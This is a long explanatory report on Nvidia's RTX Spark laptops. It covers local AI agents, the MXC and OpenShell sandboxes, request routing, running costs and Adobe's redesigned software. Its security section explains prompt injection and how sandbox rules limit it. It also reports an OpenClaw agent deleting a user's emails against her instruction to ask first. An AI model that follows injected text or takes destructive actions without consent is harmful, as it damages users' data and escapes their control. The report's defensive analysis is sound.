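Georgia Coggan tested an agent with Blender for Creative Bloq's *I used Nvidia RTX Spark's AI agent to run Blender*, published on 15 October, the day before the laptops went on sale. Coggan ran the Hermes agent and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B locally on an Asus ProArt P16 with 32 GB of memory. Coggan did not know how to use Blender and chose it to see how far a complete beginner could get, how quickly the agent worked and whether it could do the job of a teammate. The article calls Hermes, OpenClaw and Perplexity "built-in" agents, but Coggan had to install Hermes, which was straightforward.

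Qwen3.8 27B suits the laptop's memory because it takes about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves room for Windows and Blender. Bolt 74B, which came out on the day of the article, would have left much less. But Qwen3.8 27B was the slowest model in Nvidia's comparison, at 28 tokens per second. If a scene takes 20 tool calls of 300 tokens each, generating them would take about three and a half minutes, compared with a little over a minute for Bolt 74B at the best speed Nvidia reported. Reading the results and running Blender would add to both times.

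A beginner can judge well whether an agent makes a difficult program approachable, but not whether the work is good. A 3D artist would want to know whether the objects have clean geometry and sensible names, so somebody can edit them later. Creative Bloq planned a more thorough test in which a professional would use several applications.

### Sharing the graphics processor

A background agent's language model shares the graphics processor with the program in the foreground, such as a game or Blender's preview, and each slows the other down. On 28 October, Nvidia announced a setting for this in NVIDIA App, its settings program. Rastogi explains that users can prioritize the program they are working in or give the agent more of the processor. The setting is under System and then Advanced, and it works only if hardware-accelerated GPU scheduling is on in Windows.

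The control divides the processor's computing capacity, and Rastogi gives no measurements of its effect. It probably does little about memory use. Bolt 74B still takes up 22 GB while the user plays a game, and the model and the game still share the memory bandwidth that usually limits the model's speed. On a laptop with 32 GB, closing the agent before starting a large game may work better than adjusting the setting.

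### What MXC enforces

A Windows program normally runs with the full permissions of the user who started it, so it can open that person's documents, connect to the internet and start other programs. This is tolerable for a word processor because its developers decided in advance what it would do. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent is different because it often generates new code for each prompt, and that code can read files, make changes and chain many operations together.

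Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, let an agent run with less authority than its user. The application's developer lists what the agent needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs, so enforcement does not depend on what the model outputs. Microsoft released an early preview in June. *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* (Chiappetta and Killian, 2026) reports that Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October. That was six days before Nvidia's announcement. MXC also works on Linux and macOS.

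The rules cover three areas, according to Microsoft's code repository for MXC. File rules list the folders that the agent may only read and those it may also change. Network rules control outgoing connections. Interface rules control access to the clipboard, the display and other programs' windows. The interface rules matter because people copy passwords to the clipboard and because an agent that works through MCP seldom needs to see the screen. An agent that operates the mouse and keyboard, like H Company's, must see it.

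In June, the Windows version still could not filter connections by address, though MXC could send an agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that can do the filtering. Developers also could not list forbidden folders, so anyone who gave an agent the whole Documents folder apparently had no way to exclude the tax records inside it. The general release may have fixed both problems.

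*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the software, lists a restricted process as MXC's default enclosure on Windows, with stronger options up to a full virtual machine, which runs its own copy of an operating system. A restricted process starts quickly and takes little memory, but it shares the core of Windows with everything else, and a flaw there could let the agent escape. A virtual machine is harder to escape from but needs its own memory, which is scarce on a PC already holding a 22 GB model.

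### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source runtime for agents, and on Windows it runs on top of MXC. Nvidia introduced it in March as part of NemoClaw, a package released in response to security and privacy concerns about OpenClaw. MXC is mainly a tool for developers, who decide what their application may do, while OpenShell lets the user or a company's administrator set the rules.

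The Linux version, which came first, has separate rules for files, programs and the network. The file rules work much like those in MXC. The program rules prevent the agent from gaining administrator rights and block risky requests to the operating system. The network rules block almost all access by default and permit particular addresses. They can let an agent fetch data from a site without letting it send anything there. OpenShell also supplies passwords and access keys while the agent runs, so they do not have to be stored in files inside the sandbox.

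When an agent tries to reach an address its rules don't allow, OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt. The failure goes into the model's context window like any other tool result, and the model may try another approach or report that it is stuck. The user can then permit the address without restarting the agent, but changing file or program rules requires a new sandbox. The Windows version may differ in some of these details.

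Nvidia says OpenShell also has functions that MXC lacks. It can choose between a local and a cloud model according to the user's privacy rules, and it can disguise personal information before a query leaves the PC.

Delgado gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test freely in one project folder, while the rest of the system stays off limits. The agent then doesn't have to ask permission at every step. This may be the main attraction for most people, since a user who has to approve fifty actions in an hour will soon approve them without reading them.

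A home user, however, may not know which folders and addresses an agent needs. Rules that are too tight make the agent fail in confusing ways, and the obvious fix is to loosen them until it works. Companies have more help, because Microsoft's Agent 365 lets administrators find, monitor and control the agents on employees' PCs. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes Microsoft's plan to connect Agent 365 to MXC and to the security products that many companies already use. At home, an agent's safety will usually depend on the developer's default rules.

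### Which applications had the protections

According to the announcement reproduced in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*, updates to all six applications improve security "with OpenShell and Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)". Later announcements show that at least two of the applications did not yet have OpenShell when the laptops went on sale, although that sentence could easily suggest that all six ran inside both.

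| Date in 2026 | Protection |
|---|---|
| June | Nvidia promises OpenShell and Microsoft's protections for the Windows versions of Hermes and OpenClaw |
| 7 October | Microsoft makes MXC generally available |
| 13 October | Nvidia mentions OpenShell and MXC for all six applications |
| 28 October | Nvidia announces OpenShell for Hermes |
| 1 December | Nvidia announces a beta version of OpenShell for Perplexity's Windows app, due later that week |

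Someone who bought a laptop on 16 October and chose Hermes, as Coggan did, therefore waited at least twelve days for OpenShell. Perplexity's users waited about seven weeks for a beta version. They may have had some protection in the meantime, since Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* presents Perplexity as an example of an agent using MXC. GitHub Copilot's command-line version also uses MXC for its local sandbox, according to the MXC notes. The promise for OpenClaw, which prompted much of this work, dates from June. Buyers should check that the sandbox is on before they connect an email account to it.

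Delgado also mentions Arc, a desktop agent from the business software company ServiceNow, which was not among the six. ServiceNow built Arc on OpenShell from the start, which avoids a common problem with adding a sandbox later. An application that has always had full access tends to rely on that access in places its developers have forgotten.

### Misleading text and honest mistakes

The main objection to these agents is that they need access to private files and accounts to be useful, but the models that direct them are easy to mislead. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email or web page as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. It may therefore follow instructions in a document as though the user had written them. This is called prompt injection. Training makes it less frequent, but no developer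 has eliminated it.

In a June article for developers, Nvidia acknowledged that agents working with personal files and applications "pose real prompt injection risks". It offered MXC as the protection because MXC keeps the agent from reaching the full system. MXC does this, but the agent can still reach the files that matter to most people, because they have just given it permission to read them.

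In its installation guide for OpenClaw, last updated on 22 October, Nvidia warns more bluntly that the risk "increases significantly" if the user allows the agent to run commands or connects outside accounts, and that without proper isolation the set-up could expose sensitive data. Yet those features make OpenClaw an assistant rather than a chatbot. Creative Bloq's *RTX Spark's local AI wants to be your chief of staff* describes an RTX Spark demonstration that relied on them. The presenter proposed a local agent with full access to the user's Gmail, calendar and documents, which would sort out the day's priorities and offer to take over some of the work. The writer found the idea interesting but not ready for a real office.

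An agent can also do damage without anyone trying to mislead it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from her inbox, although she had told it to ask before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the inbox was too large for the context window, so the software condensed the earlier text and lost her instruction.

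This is a single case on different hardware, but its cause is common. Every agent with a limited context window has to discard or condense some of its context during a long job, and local models tend to have smaller windows than cloud models. Agents also often make mistakes in the task itself, as Bolt 74B's benchmark scores show. Most of these mistakes only waste time, but sometimes the agent changes or deletes the wrong file.

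### How far a sandbox helps

A sandbox can solve part of this problem. Yue's instruction was only text in the context window, so it stopped working when that text disappeared. A rule in OpenShell or MXC is outside the model, so it still applies if the model loses an instruction or reads a malicious document. If the rules had allowed Yue's agent to read mail but not change it, the deletions would have failed. Attempts to reach files outside the permitted folders or addresses outside the permitted list would also fail, provided the sandbox itself has no flaws.

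However, the sandbox does not protect against harmful actions that its rules allow. It cannot determine whether the user wanted the agent to send a particular email. If an agent may read private documents and send mail, a misleading message could cause it to send those documents to a stranger without breaking any rule. Running the model locally means the data need not go to an AI company's servers for processing, but an agent with an internet connection can still send it elsewhere.

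Other programs are another weak point. In the table example, Hermes might be in a sandbox while Blender runs outside it with the user's full permissions. Blender can run Python scripts, which can open files unrelated to 3D modelling. The risk is small if the MCP server offers only narrow tools, such as adding an object or changing a colour, but a server that accepts any script lets the agent act through Blender and largely defeats the sandbox. Chiappetta and Killian list tools among the things that MXC can restrict, so a developer can deal with this, but only by treating each connected application as part of the agent.

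Confirmation boxes cover some of what other limits do not. Microsoft recommends that developers keep human approval for sensitive actions, and Perplexity's application requests permission before it sends anything to a cloud model. Confirmation boxes work best when they are rare and specific, for example before a payment or before deleting more than a few files.

The most dependable precaution is to avoid giving one agent private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents the agent from leaking the data. An agent that searches tax returns for avoidable fees can work without an internet connection, because the model is on the laptop. An agent that browses the web can run in a sandbox that contains no personal files. The OpenClaw secretary is harder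 to make safe because answering email requires all three, so for now it seems wise to let it draft replies and have the user send them.

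## Routing requests between home computers and the cloud

An agent can use a model on its own computer, on another PC in the house or on a company's server. Three Nvidia tools affect where its requests go. PAIR spreads requests across the computers in a home, and NeMo Switchyard chooses between models of different strength and price. OpenShell, which also provides the sandbox, can keep requests from going to the cloud.

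### PAIR

Nvidia released a beta of its free, open-source Personal AI Router (PAIR) in early September. It is for agents with subagents, such as Hermes, whose requests queue on one graphics processor while other PCs in the house may be idle.

The user installs PAIR on each computer. Nvidia explains in a technical post that the computers find each other through mDNS, which lets devices announce themselves on the local network. PAIR blocks all communication between the machines until the user approves the pairing, then encrypts their traffic.

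Every machine that processes requests has its own model server, such as Ollama or LM Studio. PAIR takes over the network port the agent is set up to use for that server, so the agent needs no changes. For each request, PAIR rules out machines that are offline or lack the exact model requested. It then picks one of the remaining machines based on how many jobs each is running and how busy its graphics processor is, and passes that machine's answer back to the agent.

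If someone starts a game on the desktop, PAIR can send new requests elsewhere. A laptop that goes to sleep drops out of the pool and rejoins when it wakes. A request already under way cannot move, so switching off the machine processing it presumably loses the answer and forces the agent to send the request again. PAIR also cannot combine the memory of several machines, so two laptops with 32 GB each cannot run a model that needs 48 GB.

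Nvidia demonstrated PAIR with five Hermes subagents that used Qwen3.6 35B-A3B to turn an invented household's inbox into a plan for the week. One RTX Spark laptop took 18 minutes on average. Adding a DGX Spark and a GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card reduced the time to 8 minutes and 48 seconds. Nvidia calls the demonstration unofficial, and it does not include a time for the RTX 5090 alone. That card has more than six times the memory bandwidth of RTX Spark, so it might have matched the group on its own. Nvidia does not list machine speed among the factors PAIR uses to choose a machine, and one slow machine can delay a plan that needs results from all five subagents.

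On 13 October, Nvidia announced the end of PAIR's beta. Nvidia's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems*, a guide to version 1.0.0, describes a redesigned text interface and support for llama.cpp, which PAIR can now install automatically in a version for RTX Spark's Arm-based Windows. The guide also covers Intel Macs, whereas the beta required an Apple M4 chip or newer. PAIR may understate the available graphics memory on Windows machines with unified memory, a flaw that particularly affects RTX Spark owners.

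### How Switchyard picks a model

NeMo Switchyard, which Nvidia released on 11 August, is a library that developers build into their agents. Hermes added it on 28 October, and according to Delgado, ServiceNow's Arc uses it to send difficult queries to larger models. Developers list the available models, local or in the cloud, and choose a routing method. Nvidia describes four methods in its introduction to the library.

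The simplest method is a classifier, a language model that reads the request and assigns it to one of the listed models, which usually handles the rest of the session. The stage router chooses a model based on the agent's recent tool use. It sends the next step to the stronger model after severe errors or long, fruitless exploration, and to the cheaper one during steady editing. Escalation starts every session on the cheaper model. A second model, the judge, reads each completed turn, and if it finds sustained trouble, the session moves to the stronger model.

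The fourth method, the prefill router, uses the internal activity of a language model as it processes the prompt. A small trained network uses this activity to estimate how likely each available model is to answer correctly, and the router weighs the estimates against cost and speed. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, says this method is still at the research stage.

LangChain, an Nvidia partner, also ran the most detailed test of Switchyard. In *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) used 145 tasks in customer support, incident investigation and office automation, averaging 6.3 model calls each. The cheap model was Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the expensive one was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge, and two bad verdicts in a row moved a task to Opus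 permanently. All three models ran in the cloud.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost per run of 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Routed between the two | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Routing cut the cost by 74% compared with using Opus alone. Opus handled 7% of the calls but accounted for 68% of the bill, and the judge accounted for another 21%. Costs were also hard to predict, ranging from $2.16 to $3.61 over five runs of the same tasks.

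The test gives little evidence that the router chose well. Tangedipalli and Singh acknowledge that its 2.3-point lead over Lightning alone was smaller than the 2.7 points by which individual runs varied. Giving Opus a random 21% of the tasks and Lightning the rest would have done about as well, since it would also cost $3.00 per run and should get about 79.5% right. The tasks were fairly easy for both models, though, and a harder set might include more tasks that need Opus for the judge to identify.

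Other results also come from Nvidia or its partners. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient* (Briski, 2026) reports that routing kept "frontier-level accuracy" at nearly a third of the cost of Opus 4.8 on an internal Nvidia benchmark. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, applied stage routing to Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, the pair scored 50.6%, within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone, at about 28% lower cost. This result is more convincing because the tasks were hard, but Kimi K2.7 is far too large to run on an RTX Spark laptop.

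TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* points out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in routing, since small open models can run on hardware it sells. LangChain estimates that the judge adds about 0.7 seconds to each turn.

### OpenShell's privacy settings

Switchyard's standard methods route requests based on difficulty, cost and speed. They do not check for private information, such as a tax return. Nvidia relies on OpenShell's privacy rules and masking for that.

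Nvidia's *Inference Routing*, a page of OpenShell documentation from before the October launch, describes a simpler system in which an agent in the sandbox sends its requests to a fixed address, inference.local. OpenShell's "privacy router" removes any access key the agent supplied, along with most of the request's headers. It then adds the user's own key and forwards the request to the one model the user has configured.

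Routing therefore depends on a setting rather than a decision about each request. If the user configures a local model and blocks the addresses of cloud AI services, every request stays local. If the user configures a cloud model, every request to inference.local goes to that model, however private it is. Removing keys and headers does not change the text of the message. The documentation does not explain how OpenShell masks personal data, so buyers cannot assume that it does.

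Masking software generally uses a small model to find names, addresses and account numbers, then replaces them with placeholders before the text leaves the computer. It can put the originals back into the answer. Even good systems miss some personal data. OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter finds 98% of the personal data in one standard benchmark. At that rate, it would miss an average of one item in a bank statement containing 50. Context can also identify someone whose name has been masked, as in a letter about a patient with a rare illness in a small town.

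### One working day

Suppose a freelance programmer has an RTX Spark laptop and a gaming desktop, paired through PAIR, and runs Hermes in two OpenShell sandboxes. The private sandbox contains email and financial records, and its rules block all cloud models. The work sandbox contains an open-source project, and Switchyard may escalate requests there from a local model to a cloud model. The judge runs on the laptop.

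| Time | Request | Processed on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Sort the overnight email | Laptop and desktop | The private sandbox cannot reach a cloud model, and PAIR divides the subagents' requests |
| 10:00 | Rename a function throughout the project | Laptop | The judge finds no problem |
| 11:00 | Find out why a test fails | Laptop, then cloud | Two bad turns in a row trigger escalation |
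| 11:40 | Correct a typing error, in the same session | Cloud | Escalation lasts for the rest of the session |
| 14:00 | Look for avoidable fees in two years of brokerage statements | Laptop or desktop | The private sandbox cannot reach a cloud model |
| 20:00 | Summarize the day's email while someone plays a game on the desktop | Laptop | The desktop's graphics processor is busy |

The 14:00 request is both private and difficult, and no router can satisfy both needs. The programmer must either accept the local model's limits or send the statements to the cloud. Perplexity leaves this decision to the user by asking for permission.

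### What still leaves the computer

When the session escalates at 11:00, the cloud model knows nothing about it, so Hermes has to send the whole context. This includes:

- the agent's standing instructions, its tool descriptions and any saved notes about the user that it has loaded
- the user's messages and the local model's earlier answers
- the contents of every file, web page and error message that the agent has read in the session and that is still in the context window.

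The cloud provider also receives the user's account key and internet address. Every later turn in the session goes to the provider, along with any new files the agent has opened. Files the agent has not read stay on the laptop.

Walker promises that running a model locally keeps "locally processed code and files on the PC". That is true as long as the session stays local, but if it later moves to the cloud, the contents of files the local model has already read can be sent too. Starting a new session for each job limits how much earlier text is sent.

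A judge in the cloud would expose much more. In LangChain's set-up, Gemini read each completed turn until the task escalated, so text would have left a home computer even when the cheap model handled the whole task. A local judge would avoid this, and is one of the things Tangedipalli and Singh would test next.

Some data leaves the computer even if every model runs locally. A web search sends the search terms to a search company, and an email goes through a mail provider. PAIR sends prompts to other computers in the home, where the model server has to read them unencrypted, so it is best to pair only with computers whose owners the user trusts. Nvidia states without qualification in its FAQ that prompts and files stay on the local network, but the guide to version 1.0.0 adds the necessary condition that the application, the source of the model, the server and the paired computers are all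 local.

### When a laptop pays for itself

Walker's other claim is that local models avoid the cloud's per-token charges. Whether this makes up for the price of the laptop depends on how much work it does and on which cloud model it replaces. The following estimate uses these assumptions:

- The laptop costs $2,599, the lowest launch price, and has enough memory for Bolt 74B.
- Bolt 74B writes 84 tokens per second, Nvidia's figure for coding.
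- Each task resembles those in LangChain's test, with 6.3 model calls, and each call produces 300 tokens. Writing them takes about 22 seconds, which the estimate doubles to 45 to allow for reading prompts and running tools.
- The laptop draws 100 watts while working, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about 0.02 cents per task.
- Cloud prices are those that LangChain paid in August: 7.9 cents per task for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 cents for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

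days to break even = laptop price ÷ (tasks per day × (cloud cost per task − electricity per task))

| Tasks per day | Laptop's working time | Break-even against Opus 4.8 | Break-even against Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 minutes | 4.5 years | 75 years |
| 200 | 2.5 hours | 5 months | 7.5 years |
| 1,920 | 24 hours | 17 days | 9 months |

The Lightning column is the fairer comparison, because Lightning is the kind of open model the laptop could run. The Opus column applies only to tasks that the local model does as well as Opus. A cloud company would probably charge more for Bolt 74B than for Lightning, because Bolt has about three times as many active parameters. If it charged three times as much, the laptop would break even after 24 years of light use or three months of constant use.

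For someone who needs a new laptop anyway, only the extra cost of RTX Spark matters. If that is $1,000, all the times in the table fall by about 60%. Even then, a person who gives an agent 20 small tasks a day would save only about ten cents a day compared with Lightning in the cloud, so saving money is a poor reason for light users to buy one. Constant use, at 1,920 tasks a day, can pay off within a year, but few people have that many tasks for an agent.

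Hybrid routing between a laptop and the cloud does not save much money. In LangChain's routed runs, Lightning accounted for about 31 cents of the $3.00 and the judge for 64 cents. Moving both to a laptop would save the light user about 13 cents a day, before the cost of electricity, and the bill for Opus would stay the same.

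## Photoshop, Premiere and Substance 3D

Light use of an agent does not justify the price of an RTX Spark laptop, but many professional photo and video editors already spend that much on a computer. Nvidia and Adobe promised that Photoshop and Premiere, Adobe's programs for images and video, would run up to twice as fast. Adobe also planned changes to Substance 3D, its group of programs for 3D surfaces and scenes. Adobe's *Your creative work, supercharged* (2026) set out the plans on 31 May, the day before Nvidia unveiled the chip.

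### How Photoshop combines layers

A Photoshop document is usually a stack of layers. A portrait might have the photograph at the bottom and retouching, a shadow and text on separate layers above it, so that the user can change one without damaging the others. To show the picture, Photoshop combines the layers into a single image, a process called compositing.

Photoshop works from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer has an opacity, a, and a blend mode, which is a rule for mixing its colours with those beneath. For a pixel on an opaque background:

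new value = a × blended value + (1 − a) × value below

In the Multiply mode, which suits shadows, the blended value is the product of the two layers. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0.5 in the shadow layer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the blended value is 0.4. At 75% opacity, the result is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Photoshop repeats this for every pixel, colour channel and layer. Changing a low layer alters the input to every layer above it, so the program has to recompute them all.

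Although the layers depend on each other, the pixels in most blend modes do not, so a graphics processor with 6,144 cores can work on thousands of them at once. Photoshop has used graphics processors for years to display the canvas and run certain filters, while the main processor did most of the compositing. Adobe's new design puts "GPU-accelerated compositing at its core", so the image can stay on the graphics processor from filter to screen.

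A layer of a 45-megapixel photo takes 360 MB at 16 bits per channel, so 20 full layers take 7.2 GB. RTX Spark can read that much from memory in about 26 milliseconds, fast enough in principle to redraw the picture more than 30 times a second. A separate graphics card on an eight-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, common in laptops, would need nearly a quarter of a second just to receive the layers. It would have to receive them only once if they all fitted in its own memory, but they would nearly fill an 8 GB card. On any machine, Photoshop can also save work by computing only the visible part of the image.

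Adobe also promised live filters, which update while the user moves a slider. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A blur that reaches 50 pixels in each direction, done in one horizontal and one vertical pass, takes 202 multiplications per pixel and channel, or about 27 billion for the 45-megapixel photo. This again repeats one small calculation many times, which suits a graphics processor. Adobe promised high dynamic range too, along with brushes that imitate oil and watercolour.

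### A clip's path through Premiere

Premiere has also long used graphics processors. Well before RTX Spark, NVIDIA promoted new GPU-accelerated effects in Premiere on PCs with GeForce cards. In May, Adobe promised a new video pipeline, the chain of steps from the stored file to the finished one, designed around the RTX Spark chip's unified memory.

A camera's video file is heavily compressed, so a dedicated circuit in the graphics processor, the decoder, first expands it into separate frames. Walker says the desktops can smoothly edit 4:2:2 video, which keeps twice as much colour detail as the 4:2:0 format of most consumer video. Nvidia's graphics processors before Blackwell could not decode 4:2:2 video in hardware.

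The general-purpose cores then apply colour correction and effects. For accuracy, editing software often stores each colour value in 32 bits at this stage, which makes a 4K frame 133 MB. If an effect runs only on the main processor, a PC with a separate graphics card has to copy the frame to main memory and back. Over the eight-lane connection, the round trip takes about 8 milliseconds, a quarter of the time available for each frame at 30 frames per second. With unified memory, the main processor can read the frame where it is, if Adobe has written the software to do so.

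When every effect runs on the graphics processor, a separate graphics card doesn't need such copies either, so unified memory saves little and memory speed matters more. Each effect that runs as a separate step reads and writes the whole frame, using about 8 GB/s at 30 frames per second. Ten such effects would use nearly a third of RTX Spark's 273 GB/s bandwidth. The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark as the chip that finally makes local AI* gives 546 GB/s for Apple's M4 Max, which also has unified memory.

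AI features use the Tensor Cores through TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained neural networks faster. TensorRT merges consecutive operations, so intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back, and picks the routine that runs each operation fastest on a given chip. It may also use fewer bits per number. Premiere uses TensorRT-RTX, the version for PCs, which finishes this optimization on the user's machine, so a feature can take longer the first time it is used.

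When the editor clicks on a cyclist to brighten only that figure, Premiere's Object Mask feature runs a neural network that marks the cyclist's pixels and tracks the cyclist through later frames. The brightening effect reads this mask from the same memory. On export, another dedicated circuit, the encoder, compresses the finished frames, and Premiere writes the file to the drive.

### Substance 3D

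Substance 3D Painter lets artists paint surfaces such as rust or leather onto a 3D model. It also uses layers, but each can affect several images at once, such as colour, roughness and height. An 8K image with four 16-bit channels takes 537 MB, so a few detailed objects can fill the memory of a small graphics card.

In *Adobe RTX Spark*, Stout reports that the chip speeds up Painter's most demanding texturing steps. Baking, which usually takes a long time, calculates properties of the model, such as how much light reaches each crevice, and stores them as images. In May, Adobe promised native versions of Painter and Stager, its program for arranging and lighting scenes. By 18 November, Painter 12.2 had a native Arm version in public beta, according to Walker, who does not mention Stager.

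### Which AI features run on the laptop

Nearly all of the AI features in these announcements existed before RTX Spark, and only control by local agents is new. Some of the existing features now run faster, while others run on Adobe's servers and gain little from the chip.

| Feature | What it does | Where it runs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Tool (Photoshop) | Erases an object and fills the gap | Laptop, or Adobe's servers in its generative mode | Faster on the laptop |
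| Object Mask (Premiere) | Outlines and follows a person or object | Laptop | Faster |
| Enhance Speech (Premiere) | Cleans up recorded voices | Laptop | Faster |
| Scene Edit Detection (Premiere) | Finds the cuts in a finished video | Laptop | Faster |
| Auto Reframe (Premiere) | Keeps the subject in view when the picture's shape changes | Laptop | Faster |
| Generative Fill (Photoshop) | Creates new parts of an image | Adobe's servers | No faster generation |
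| Generative Extend (Premiere) | Adds a little footage to a clip | Adobe's servers | No faster generation |
| Control by Hermes (Photoshop) | Carries out written instructions | Laptop, if the agent's model is local | New |

Generative Fill and Generative Extend use Firefly, Adobe's family of image and video models. Adobe named both features in May and wrote in the next sentence that RTX Spark "helps take these capabilities further", at up to twice the speed. RedShark News took this to mean that both "will also benefit". A faster laptop can help with making the selection beforehand and blending in the result, but most of the wait is for Adobe's servers, so the wait would be about as long on a much cheaper computer.

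The same applies to Frame.io, Adobe's online service for sharing and reviewing video. Stout reports that in early tests on selected jobs, Adobe created the data for searching footage about five times faster. The gains come from Nvidia software in Adobe's cloud, so Frame.io customers should get them whatever computer they own.

Agents have received the most attention. In *Can NVIDIA and Adobe work together to get creatives to actually like AI?*, Einarsson (2026) presented local agents in Photoshop as new with RTX Spark and advised cautious optimism. At the Adobe MAX conference, visitors typed instructions, and Hermes operated Photoshop and the image program ComfyUI to turn their sketches into finished pictures and animations. Walker adds that the same combination can animate an image "entirely on device", from isolating the subject to producing the video. People who cannot send a client's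 pictures to a server can use this instead of Firefly. Adobe has a separate plan for agents inside its programs.

The remaining improvements, which don't involve AI, include faster compositing and blurs in Photoshop, faster playback and export in Premiere, and the native Arm versions. These may well matter more in daily work, since editors play back a timeline far more often than they remove someone from a shot.

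### The claim of doubled performance

Adobe first promised "up to 2x faster AI, editing, coloring and effects", but did not name specific tasks or say what it had compared or how. It could have compared the old and new versions on one RTX Spark laptop, a translated version with a native one, or RTX Spark with a different computer. Only the first comparison would show how much the redesign improved speed.

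There was also little to measure in May, because Adobe had not finished the software, so The Decoder described the doubling as Adobe's goal. By 16 October the wording was firmer. Stout reported Adobe as saying that the rebuilt programs "can deliver" it, although the updates were still to come. Moon (2026) used the past tense in *Adobe rebuilt Photoshop and Premiere for NVIDIA's RTX Spark platform*, a month before Nvidia described Photoshop's new engine as a preview.

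In November, Walker gave two narrower figures for Adobe's programs. One is for Illustrator, Adobe's drawing program, whose native version has "up to 30% higher performance than its emulated version". This is the only figure with a clear baseline, and it measures how much emulation slows the program. At best, a job that took ten minutes in the emulated version would take a little under eight in the native one.

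The other is "more than 50% quicker turnaround" for H.264 video, the most common format for finished files. A ten-minute export would take less than five minutes if the time fell by more than half, or less than 6 minutes 40 seconds if the speed rose by more than half. Walker does not say which is meant or what the comparison was. The text links the gain to better support for professional camera formats, so it may apply only to projects that use them.

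Even an accurate "up to 2x" for one step would make a whole job less than twice as fast. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If effects take up half of a ten-minute export, doubling their speed shortens the export to seven and a half minutes, making it 1.33 times as fast. The speedup doesn't reduce the time the editor spends deciding where to cut.

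### Independent tests

Reviewers could not check the promise for Photoshop at launch because Adobe had not released the new engine. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* found that Apple had the faster main processor but that RTX Spark's graphics processor was exceptionally strong. The more work Adobe moves from the main processor to the graphics processor, the better RTX Spark should do against a MacBook.

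Creative Bloq's *ASUS ProArt P14 (2026, RTX Spark) review*, published two days after the laptops went on sale, reported "some excellent scores in testing" from a machine with 32 GB of memory. It listed the optimized Adobe programs as a strength, and the price and compatibility with some other programs as weaknesses. The reviewer, Ian Evenden, noted that Nvidia had aimed the chip mainly at AI development, though creative work also benefits.

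Tests of older machines suggest that Apple will be hard to beat. *Apple's M5 Pro & M5 Max easily beat the RTX 5090* (Osthoff, 2026) compared laptops in March using PugetBench, which times set tasks in real creative programs. AMD's Strix Halo, which also has a large graphics processor and shared memory, fell far behind Apple's chips in Photoshop and Premiere and kept up only in Lightroom, Adobe's program for organizing and developing photos. A laptop with an Intel Panther Lake processor and an RTX 5070 could not keep up with Apple's chips either.

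That last result is probably the most useful one for RTX Spark, because Nvidia puts the chip's graphics performance close to a laptop RTX 5070's. Notebookcheck had been more hopeful in June, when it expected RTX Spark's graphics processor to perform between the M5 Pro and the M5 Max in creative programs, and far ahead of Strix Halo. The two views are compatible because the forecast covered only the graphics processor, while a PugetBench score also depends on the main processor, especially in Photoshop.

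All of Osthoff's results predate Adobe's redesign, which could change the ranking. The redesign could also help Apple and AMD, since compositing on a graphics processor doesn't require an Nvidia chip. TensorRT runs only on Nvidia hardware, so RTX Spark is most likely to keep an advantage over other machines in the AI features.

### From promise to delivery

Native Arm versions of Adobe's programs are older than the launch coverage suggests. Photoshop has had one for Windows since May 2021, though with a few features missing, according to Adobe's *Photoshop ARM processor support*. In May 2024, according to Windows Central's *Adobe brings native Windows on Arm support to Premiere Pro, After Effects*, Adobe pledged full support for Arm-based Windows. It later released native versions of its video and audio programs for laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. The beta versions that Gibson mentions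 were therefore not the first native ones, and were probably adapted to Nvidia's chip.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Native Photoshop for Arm-based Windows |
| January 2026 | Version 26.0 of the audio editor Audition, native on Snapdragon; Premiere and After Effects also became native with 26.0 |
| 31 May | Adobe promises the redesign for "later this year" |
| June | Nvidia promises the updates for "this fall with RTX Spark" |
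| 13 October | Nvidia lists the doubled performance as "coming soon" |
| 16 October | Laptops go on sale, with native beta versions of Photoshop and Premiere |
| 18 November | Nvidia describes the native versions and faster AI features, and a preview of Photoshop's engine |

The Audition date comes from Adobe's *Features summary* (2026). Nvidia's June promise was the firmest, and Adobe only partly kept to it.

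Premiere had made the most progress by early December. Version 27.0 runs natively on RTX Spark, as do the matching versions of After Effects, Audition and Media Encoder. Premiere's AI features use TensorRT. Walker also reports that transitions and effects from Film Impact, a set of Premiere plug-ins, run faster.

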